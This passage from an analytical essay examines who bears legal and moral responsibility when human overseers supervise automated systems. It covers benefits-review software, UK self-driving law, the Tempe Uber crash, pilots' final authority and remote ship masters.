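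Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who designed the misleading control room and from managers who had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

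Elish chose a few famous accidents and says explicitly that she is studying perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. Her cases can't show how often overseers lack control or how often courts punish them unfairly. They do show that a person at the controls can make a mistake they had little chance of avoiding.

The person nearest an accident isn't always blamed for it. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technician gave it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame may therefore depend partly on how soon an accident becomes public, which is a poor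 basis for assigning it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current uses of AI. When a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching the chatbot's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that adding a human to a decision process should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides (EDPS, 2025).

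People may not hold an AI system or its developer more responsible when the overseer has less control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system left participants with six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options made no difference to how responsible participants held the AI or its developer. These judgments don't settle who was actually responsible. But if the public reasons the same way, a developer could remove most of the overseer's choices without attracting more blame.

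### Tracking and tracing

A defender of the argument can reply that employers should give operators the control that the argument assumes they have. The idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, is an attempt to specify what such control requires. Campaigners wanted humans, not algorithms, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so to remain morally responsible for them. The control has to be "meaningful" because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains, involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

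Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend, across a range of situations, including new ones. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its results seemed good until someone noticed that it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The benefits software might fail in the same way if it had learned to treat frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. It would catch some fraudsters but also stop payments to people fleeing a violent partner.

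The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. The benefits office would have the same gap if the software firm knew about the problem with addresses and only the reviewer expected to answer for mistakes.

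Responsibility can also be traced back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, an overseer has a duty to check in advance whether the set-up will let them do what the job requires. Overseers who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a harm they were powerless to stop when it happened. Designers have to make that check reasonably easy. If the overseer relied in good faith on engineers and inspectors who did their jobs badly, responsibility traces back to those engineers and inspectors.

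These conditions are demanding in some ways, but a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because meaningful human control guarantees only that a human is behind the behaviour, not that the behaviour is good. The conditions are also hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. He describes one attempt to fill the gap for automated cars, which scores how far each person connected with the car can exert meaningful control. Such a score could help an engineer compare two designs, but a court would still need to know what a particular person could have done on the day in question.

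### Accepting a role and sharing responsibility

Another reply, which has some merit, is that overseers accept responsibility when they take the job. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't excuse the result by saying they had no control over how the coin landed, because they chose to rely on it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the duties attached to a position role responsibility, and holds that someone who neglects those duties becomes a candidate for blame. A benefits reviewer who has been trained and is paid for the job can't claim that wrongful decisions are not their concern.

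However, unlike the coin-tosser, who chose the coin, the reviewer probably chose neither the software nor the number of files. By accepting the role, the reviewer promises to do the work with reasonable care, but that promise doesn't give them any extra time. An employer can't give staff control by having them sign a form that says they have it.

People who make this argument also tend to look for one person to hold accountable, though often there are several. Methnani and colleagues describe a "chain of responsibility" that runs from researchers and developers to deployers, users and policymakers. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights for the captain. Several people were responsible, and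 the hard part was working out how much responsibility each of them had.

Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. The designers' failure to include a light didn't make the sleeping crew member any less careless. So neither a reviewer nor the office can escape blame merely by showing that the other was at fault. In practice, each may rely on the other to prevent the harm, which is a reason to assign specific duties in advance.

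### Four conditions of material control

Courts need something more concrete than a chain. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, comparing Spain and France, asks whether the person had a material capacity to control the process and whether they used it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the proposal sets four conditions for that capacity:

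- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately, as a matter of evidence. This makes sense, because logging doesn't give reviewers a chance to object, although a log can prove that they didn't have one.

Even if a condition was not met, the claimant still has to show that the poor oversight caused the harm or, in some cases, deprived them of a chance of avoiding it. If the overseer lacked control, a court has to determine who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions, because liability does not pass automatically to the deployer or the provider. That seems right, though it could leave a family investigating two organisations that each hold half the records.

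The four conditions don't include time, unless it counts as part of a "real" possibility of contradiction. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that uses AI agents, lists timely intervention as a separate component of oversight, alongside knowledge, observation and control. Listing time separately would be safer, because otherwise an office with a clear screen and a working button can claim to have met all four conditions even if its staff have too little time to intervene.

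### Deterrence and the penalty ceiling

A threat can only change what a person is able to choose. This weakens the argument that blaming a powerless overseer, though unfair, is worthwhile because it keeps overseers alert. Fear of a penalty may well lead a reviewer to read the file if they have time, but a reviewer without time may instead cancel every doubtful decision or look for another job. Increasing a fine also adds little deterrence once it exceeds what the person owns. These are reasons to direct the incentive at the firm, which sets the workload and has more money.

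Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models one such incentive. A firm sells expert work produced with AI and says that it keeps people who can catch the AI's errors. The client can't see whether this is true, so the firm promises to pay a penalty if the work fails. The question is how large a penalty the courts will enforce. The main variables are:

- *v*, the client's loss if the work fails
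- *L*, the sum the firm promises to pay if the client proves the failure
- *θ*, the chance that the client can prove a failure that has occurred
- *m*, the multiple of the loss that the parties expect courts to enforce
- *λ*, the extra multiple a court allows if it accepts that the penalty protects a legitimate interest
- *F(m)*, the share of cases in which a penalty of *m* times the loss is large enough to make the promise work

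Because the client collects only when it can prove the failure, *L* must be at least *v/θ* to cover the loss on average. For a loss of £100,000 and a 60% chance of proof, *L* must be at least about £167,000. Courts will enforce at most *m* times *v*, so the promise works only if *m* is at least 1/*θ*, which is about 1.67 in this example. Proof is never certain, so this threshold is always above 1, and if courts enforce only the actual loss (*m* = 1), no firm can make a promise that works and *F(1)* is zero.

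Bauer then assumes that a court accepts the legitimate interest, which here is the upkeep of human oversight, only in cases where the promise would work at the expected multiple. It enforces 1 + *λ* times the loss in those cases and just the loss in all others. The average is therefore:

(1 − *F(m)*) × 1 + *F(m)* × (1 + *λ*) = 1 + *λF(m)*

Expectations are stable when this average equals the *m* that everyone expected. This is always true at *m* = 1, because if people expect courts to award only compensation, no promise works, so courts see no oversight worth protecting and award only compensation.

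If *λ* is large enough, there is a second stable outcome. For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3, because a court there accepted a default interest rate four times the standard one. The stable multiples are then 1 and 4, with a tipping point at about 1.77. If the parties expect a multiple of 1.6, only about 8% of cases qualify and the average falls to 1.23. No case qualifies at 1.23, so the average then falls to 1. If the parties expect 2, about 46% of cases qualify and the average rises to 2.38, then keeps climbing to 4. Two countries with identical laws and markets could end up with very different penalties because of what people there used to expect.

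The firm's ability to pay also matters. If insurers withdraw and firms can cover less than 1.77 times the loss for long enough, expectations fall to 1, and in the basic model they remain at 1 even after insurers return.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The most important is that courts recognise an interest in human oversight only where the penalty would work. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, acknowledges that no decided case supports this, and that a single ruling against such an interest would reduce *λ* to zero in that country. The result also requires firms to write the maximum penalty into every contract and courts to enforce it in full once they recognise the interest. If courts instead enforced only the multiple the parties expected, the tipping point would disappear. Firms might also avoid the problem by calling the payment a price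 adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty. The numbers are illustrative values drawn from a few legal sources and earlier papers.

The model doesn't include reviewers becoming more attentive as the penalty rises, so it can't justify threatening them with penalties. It does show a weakness in relying on ordinary compensation to deter firms. If the chance of proof is 60%, a firm that owes only the actual loss expects to pay £60,000 for every £100,000 of harm it does. Better records would narrow the gap between payment and harm without requiring a court to accept Bauer's theory.

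### Twenty-four seconds and eight minutes

If the file of the family that lost its housing payments had contained a letter proving the software wrong, the reviewer would have needed three minutes to read it. The reviewer had only 24 seconds for each file, the same time the ambulance supervisor had for each call.

This reviewer could open the letter and press "cancel", but could not realistically contradict the software because there was no time to find out that it was wrong. Blaming the reviewer for missing the error would be unfair, and a negligence claim should also fail, since a careful person with the same 24 seconds would have missed it too. Responsibility lies with whoever set the workload, and perhaps with the software firm if its instructions said that one reviewer was enough. The answer would be different if the mistake was obvious at a glance, such as a stranger's name at the top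 of the page.

The reviewer may still be partly responsible. After a week in the job, anyone would know that 24 seconds was too short, and the duty to check the set-up suggests that the reviewer should have told a manager. A reviewer who did so and was ignored did what could reasonably be expected. One who kept quiet for fear of dismissal deserves some sympathy. It is harder to excuse a reviewer who signed a statement that they had read every file in full, because they had control over what they signed, even if not over their workload.

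Now suppose the reviewer had eight minutes for each file, understood the software and was free to overrule it, but the access log shows that they never opened the file in question. All four of Silva Urdaneta's conditions are met, the reviewer had enough time, and they didn't use the control they had. The original argument works in this case, and the reviewer can fairly be blamed.

To establish liability for the eviction, the family also has to show that reading the file would have made a difference. It probably would have if the letter was clear and took three minutes to read. If only a specialist could have understood the letter, the reviewer neglected a duty but may not have caused the loss. The reason the reviewer didn't look would also matter. Most people's attention slips after 2,000 correct decisions in a row, which makes the lapse easier to understand but doesn't excuse it. And if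 the log had shown unopened files every day for a month, the manager who could have read it would also have had time to act.

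## Drivers, remote operators and companies behind automated vehicles

Road law mostly settles in advance who is responsible for how a car drives, whereas whether a benefits reviewer had real control over a decision may only become clear afterwards, when someone checks the log. If a car's software only assists, the person at the wheel is the driver and is responsible for how the car moves, even while the software steers. If the law recognises the car as driving itself, that person is no longer responsible for the driving, and a company takes on most of the duties.

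The two kinds of car can look the same from the driver's seat, so their names matter. Tesla called its most advanced driving software "Full Self-Driving", although the driver must supervise it. In November 2026 the company renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking wider approval (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). British regulations restricting the marketing of automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*). A driver who believes the old name may stop watching the road even though the law still treats them as driving. The maker may have to pay some of the damages, as a Florida jury decided in a 2025 case against Tesla, but that does not excuse the driver.

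### The British self-driving test

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel "autonomously" and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass it on a dry motorway and fail it in a snowy village.

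Under the monitoring condition, a car that almost never makes a mistake is still not travelling autonomously if it needs somebody to watch it and be ready to brake. The Act doesn't say that this person has to be in the car, so an employee watching a video feed with a hand on a brake control would presumably also count as monitoring it.

The Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The government published its draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation proposed ten principles and closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under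 the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

### Who takes over from the driver

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. The government expects this entity to be the software developer or the manufacturer, according to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

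Some authorised cars will still need someone in the driving seat who can take control. Section 46 defines this person as the user-in-charge. Journeys that don't require anyone in that seat will need a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. The licence partly certifies that the firm is fit to oversee those journeys.

Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity for how the car steers, brakes and uses its signals and lights, but section 49 treats them as the driver for all other purposes. A user-in-charge who is drunk or has no driving licence therefore commits an offence even if the car drives perfectly. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, for example with a wheel about to come off. Ministers can change how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge, which could matter for rules such as the ban on using a hand-held phone.

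Under the Act, an authorised car that runs a red light commits a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if an individual were in control. Neither the user-in-charge nor the company has committed a driving offence. Ministers can respond by suspending or withdrawing the authorisation, and the Act also provides for compliance notices and financial penalties.

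The Act's main criminal offences for companies are giving the government false safety information and withholding information they have to provide. A company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual who is also guilty of the offence faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody.

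So a company commits none of these information offences if it honestly discloses a weakness, the government authorises the car anyway and the weakness causes a pedestrian's death. This is defensible, because the regulator knew about the risk and accepted it. But the pedestrian's family might reasonably expect a criminal trial, and there might not be one without evidence for a more general charge, such as corporate manslaughter.

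### What is in force

The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, shows that most of this was not yet in force, including the authorisation scheme, operator licensing and the user-in-charge provisions. Until the full scheme starts, which is planned for the second half of 2027, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge or rely on the immunity.

Part 5 of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, has applied since 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* lists section 84, on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, among the exceptions. The government can still suspend or withdraw a permit.

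Companies can already apply to run cars with nobody in the driving seat, under a temporary arrangement the government describes in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). A successful applicant gets a special order exempting the vehicle from certain rules, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended. The government also lists the vehicle as self-driving under a 2018 Act. A service that carries passengers also needs a permit. During the pilots, the permit holder and its partners have the duties that the 2024 Act will later divide between several roles.

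### A handover on the motorway

Suppose the whole Act is in force, and a commuter has a car with a feature authorised for motorways in dry weather. When it starts to rain, the car issues a "transition demand" for the commuter to take control within 30 seconds. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds, but requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for how the car drives |
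|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | The commuter drives onto the motorway | The commuter |
| 08:04:00 | The commuter engages the feature | The self-driving entity, to the regulator |
| 08:31:00 | Rain starts and the car issues a transition demand | Still the self-driving entity |
| 08:31:30 | The period ends with no response, and the car gives another alert | The commuter, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
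| 08:31:40 | There is a collision | Depends on what the car did |

The commuter keeps the immunity during the 30 seconds because the car must keep driving itself safely and legally until that period ends. If the car sideswipes a van at 08:31:20, the commuter has not committed a driving offence, even if they were ignoring the alarm.

Under section 48, the immunity ends with the transition period. But the car must also be able to cope with a user who does not respond, and the immunity returns if the car's failure to do so causes the act that would be an offence. If the car carries on at 70 mph and hits a lorry when it should have slowed down gradually and stopped, the commuter is probably immune. If it slows down with its hazard lights on and stops in its lane, as its authorisation allows, and a van hits it from behind, the commuter could be prosecuted for failing to take over.

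The commuter is safer from prosecution for the first collision than for the second. This makes sense because the car's failure caused the first, while the commuter could have prevented the second by responding to the alarm. Even for the second collision, section 49 does not treat the car's behaviour as the commuter's own, so the prosecution would have to show that ignoring the alarm was itself an offence, such as careless driving. A commuter who had a sudden stroke would probably have a defence under ordinary criminal law, but one who was wearing headphones would not.

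If the commuter takes the wheel late, at 08:31:25, and hits a barrier one second later, section 47 still protects them as long as the collision results from something the car did earlier. They lose that protection if their driving after the takeover contributed to the crash and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which presumably include having had control for only one second.

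Someone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out. If it had run out and they blame the car's response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data, which the self-driving entity may control. The Act allows rules requiring companies to share data and names public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as possible recipients, but it does not mention the accused motorist.

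German law requires more of drivers than the British rule does. Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driver using a highly automated feature may turn away from the traffic but must remain alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without delay when the car signals them to, and also when obvious circumstances show that the feature can no longer work as intended. A driver who noticed smoke coming from the bonnet, for example, could not wait for an alarm. The British rule is easier to apply because it depends on a recorded signal, but it relies more on the car detecting its own problems.

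### London's supervised robotaxis

The Uber and Wayve cars in London run under older law. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Transport for London licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must stay legally responsible throughout the journey. A photograph with *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over.

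The companies could have applied for a passenger permit instead. Permits are available for trials with a safety driver as well as for cars that drive themselves. A cyclist hit by the same model of car, with the same software, could therefore find different people answering for the driving:

| Arrangement | Who answers for the driving | Who else has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Private hire licence, as in September 2026 | The licensed driver | Uber, as the licensed private hire operator |
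| Permit for a trial with a safety driver | The safety driver | The permit holder |
| Permit for a pilot with an empty driver's seat | The companies, under the conditions of their approvals | The insurer, which compensates victims |
| Empty driver's seat once the full Act applies | The self-driving entity, to the regulator | The licensed operator and the permit holder |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, the safety driver in the second arrangement must also hold a taxi or private hire licence during the pilot period. Changing from a private hire licence to a permit would make little difference to that driver after a crash, because what matters is whether the car needs someone to monitor it.

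The legal and technical reasons for keeping drivers in the London cars are hard to separate, although Popa calls the reason "legal rather than technical". To run a car with an empty seat, a company has to show that nobody needs to watch it. Popa reports that no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September. A company that isn't ready to prove its software safe can sensibly keep a driver, but the driver then remains criminally liable. As the software improves, that person will find it harder to stay alert, while their legal duty stays the same.

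The choice of licensing route also changes who can stop the service. TfL issues private hire licences itself, while the national government grants permits for automated services. TfL must consent to a permit for a taxi-like service in London, but it has only six weeks to answer the formal request. If it doesn't reply in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

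The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TfL had not yet published guidance on how it would decide. The committee wanted the government to transfer the permit power to TfL, and said it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. A human driver can call an ambulance or help a frightened passenger get out, so a company that removes the driver has to provide for those tasks as well as the driving.

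### Remote staff who advise, and remote staff who drive

A car with an empty driver's seat may still get help from remote assistants in a control room. Under the British pilot guidance, a car that needs a safety driver to control or monitor it doesn't qualify for a pilot, and remote assistants can only give advice. If a broken-down lorry blocked the lane, a remote assistant could tell the car that the next lane is open, but the car would have to check for traffic and drive round the lorry by itself.

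Delay is one good reason for this limit. At 30 mph a car travels about 13 metres a second. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the assistant needs a second and a half to react, the car travels about 27 metres before anybody brakes. The assistant has plenty of time when the car is stopped behind a lorry.

Under the guidance, applicants should give evidence on the speed and coverage of the communications link and have a plan for when it fails. They also have to assess the risks of each role in the control room, including risks related to training and tiredness. The company should send an initial report within 24 hours of learning about a reportable safety incident, such as a collision.

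Once the full Act applies, it will be an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle causes a death. A person who steers a car remotely over a video link is controlling it, so they would still be a driver, not part of the operator's oversight.

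Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, oversees them remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. When the car cannot continue, it proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid white line to get past a fallen tree, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or deactivate the car. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must enter a safe state.

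The German supervisor is in a much better position than the London driver, because the car is usually stationary or able to stop when the supervisor's help is needed. The supervisor has information, a real choice and often enough time. That could change if one person had to supervise 50 cars during a snowstorm. German law also makes the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, responsible for making sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. Naming an individual makes it clear who must act, but also gives the company someone to blame. The British operator licence avoids that risk by placing the general duty on the firm.

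### California's control over driverless fleets

California regulates driverless taxis mainly through permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put the vehicles on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. The state's vehicle code uses "operator" in yet another sense, to mean the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. When the seat is empty, this definition does not give the police an obvious person to ticket.

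In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after it made an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, so they notified the company. Since July 2026, state law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The DMV can use the notice when deciding what to do about the company's permit, but the notice carries no fine.

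A permit decision can affect a whole fleet. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Britain has criminal offences for this kind of conduct, covering both false and withheld safety information.

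On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued service on city streets.

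Limiting the ban to freeways let the state deal with a weakness in Waymo's cars without removing a service that seems to be safer than human drivers elsewhere. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But that average is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway. Cars with the same software could repeat the same mistake, so a traffic fine for one car would not have dealt with the problem.

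### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified the danger but delayed its response for one second, because Uber had built in that delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency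 braking while Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said that she had been listening to the show and checking work messages on another device. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also found serious faults at Uber. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It rarely checked its video of safety drivers and had no adequate way to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually worked. The investigators attributed these faults to a poor safety culture. They also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that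 Herzberg was impaired by drugs when she crossed.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since the person with the least influence over the design was the only one convicted. But unlike a reviewer with 24 seconds per file, Vasquez probably had enough time to act and did not use it. It was fair to blame her in part, but less fair to blame only her, because Uber had chosen to have one person do a monotonous task alone and had video that would have shown how badly this was working.

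### Tempe under British law

The British Act would probably not have helped Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene, so it was not travelling autonomously and she could not have been a user-in-charge. A British prosecutor could have charged her with causing death by dangerous driving, which now carries up to life imprisonment, or by careless driving, which carries up to five years. She might have received a heavier sentence than she did in Arizona.

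The Act might not have applied to Uber either. Its information offences apply to companies that are, or are seeking to become, authorised self-driving entities or licensed operators. A company only running a trial with a safety driver might be neither. The Act also creates inspectors, who will investigate only incidents connected with authorised vehicles and will not assign blame. Older laws could apply, including the offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends heavily on how senior managers organised the work. The decisions to cut the crew and leave the video unchecked would be relevant evidence, though a jury might not consider them a gross enough failure.

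The result could have been very different if Uber had applied to run the same car with nobody in it. Software that didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk could hardly match a careful and competent driver, so an honest application should have failed. If Uber had concealed the problem to obtain authorisation and the car had then killed a pedestrian in this way, Uber could have faced the aggravated information offence. The Act's strongest protection against a crash like Tempe therefore applies to cars that no longer need a driver. A company can test unfinished software with a driver on board without first passing the self-driving test, and a driver who looks away can still be the only person prosecuted.

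## Pilots, ship's masters, clinicians and military commanders

Road law is moving responsibility for driving from the person at the wheel to a company. Aviation, shipping, medicine and the armed forces have mostly tried to leave responsibility with a trained professional, even as machines take over more of the work. Whether that is fair depends on what authority the professional keeps, and on what information and time the rules guarantee them. It also depends on how autonomous a system can become before the professional loses that authority in practice.

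### The pilot's final authority

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" under its rules. The pilot is responsible for following the rules of the air whether or not they are handling the controls, so switching on the autopilot does not change who is responsible. The pilot may break those rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

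The rules narrow this authority when there is no time to think. Airliners carry a system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend if two aircraft get dangerously close, and its designers assumed that pilots would react within about five seconds. European law requires the crew to follow the instruction immediately, even if air traffic control has told them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of a Russian airliner obeyed a controller who told them to descend, although the system was telling them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board. The rules at the time did not make clear which instruction took priority.

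In those seconds, the captain's final authority is mostly the right to refuse an instruction that would fly the aircraft into a mountain. Holding the captain responsible is still fair, because the rule specifies in advance what a competent pilot should do and pilots practise following it in simulators.

Pilots can make much less use of their final authority when they lack information. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise and counter a malfunction within about four seconds. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Both captains had full legal authority over their aircraft but little chance of saving them. The Indonesian crew had not been told the software existed. The Ethiopian crew had received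 instructions for dealing with it, issued after the first crash, but still could not regain control.

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI systems into levels according to how much they leave to the person using them, who may be a pilot, an air traffic controller or a mechanic. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the three main levels as human assistance, human-AI collaboration and advanced AI automation. The agency also calls the middle level human-AI teaming. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, divides each level in two:

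| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Takes and carries out decisions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision, towards a shared goal | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when it needs help | Limited |
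| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The pilot's traditional position starts to weaken at level 2B, because "partial" authority is hard to reconcile with "final" authority. A captain could argue that final authority includes the power to switch the system off, which is true as long as the crew can fly the aircraft without it and notice in time that they need to. At level 3A the user relies on the machine to detect its own problems, and the handover alarm in a self-driving car has the same weakness.

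EASA has to translate the AI Act's oversight requirements into aviation law. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA says the affected regulations include those on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences.

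Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In a proposed third issue of the concept paper, the agency explores operations in which the user is "remotely present, or not present". It is writing specifications for systems that leave the user some authority while still exploring those that leave little or none. That order is cautious but sensible, since nobody has yet explained what a pilot's final authority would mean at level 3B.

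The agency has been similarly cautious about removing people from the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone would keep the same legal authority but have no colleague at the controls to notice a mistake or take over if they suddenly fell ill.

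### A ship's master on shore

A ship's master, or captain, has traditionally worked on board. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted rules that allow a master to command a ship from an office. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships with functions that software or people elsewhere can operate. It applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), though IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships where practicable.

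The Code makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times", whatever the software is doing and wherever the master is. Masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any moment. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Under British law, a master can already be on shore, because the law defines the master as anyone, except a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship" (Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*).

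The master's authority varies with the task. The navigation system must not use a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it, so for planning the master is what Baum and Laux call a gate. Once the ship is under way, the system is allowed to avoid other vessels by itself, but the master can override it. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and work independently of the system it controls.

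Under the Code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, assume responsibility and take control. Before command passes to someone on shore, the new master should have enough time to become fully familiar with the ship and the control centre. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has no comparable provision on time. However, the Code gives no figure in minutes, so a shipowner and a regulator could disagree about what counts as ample.

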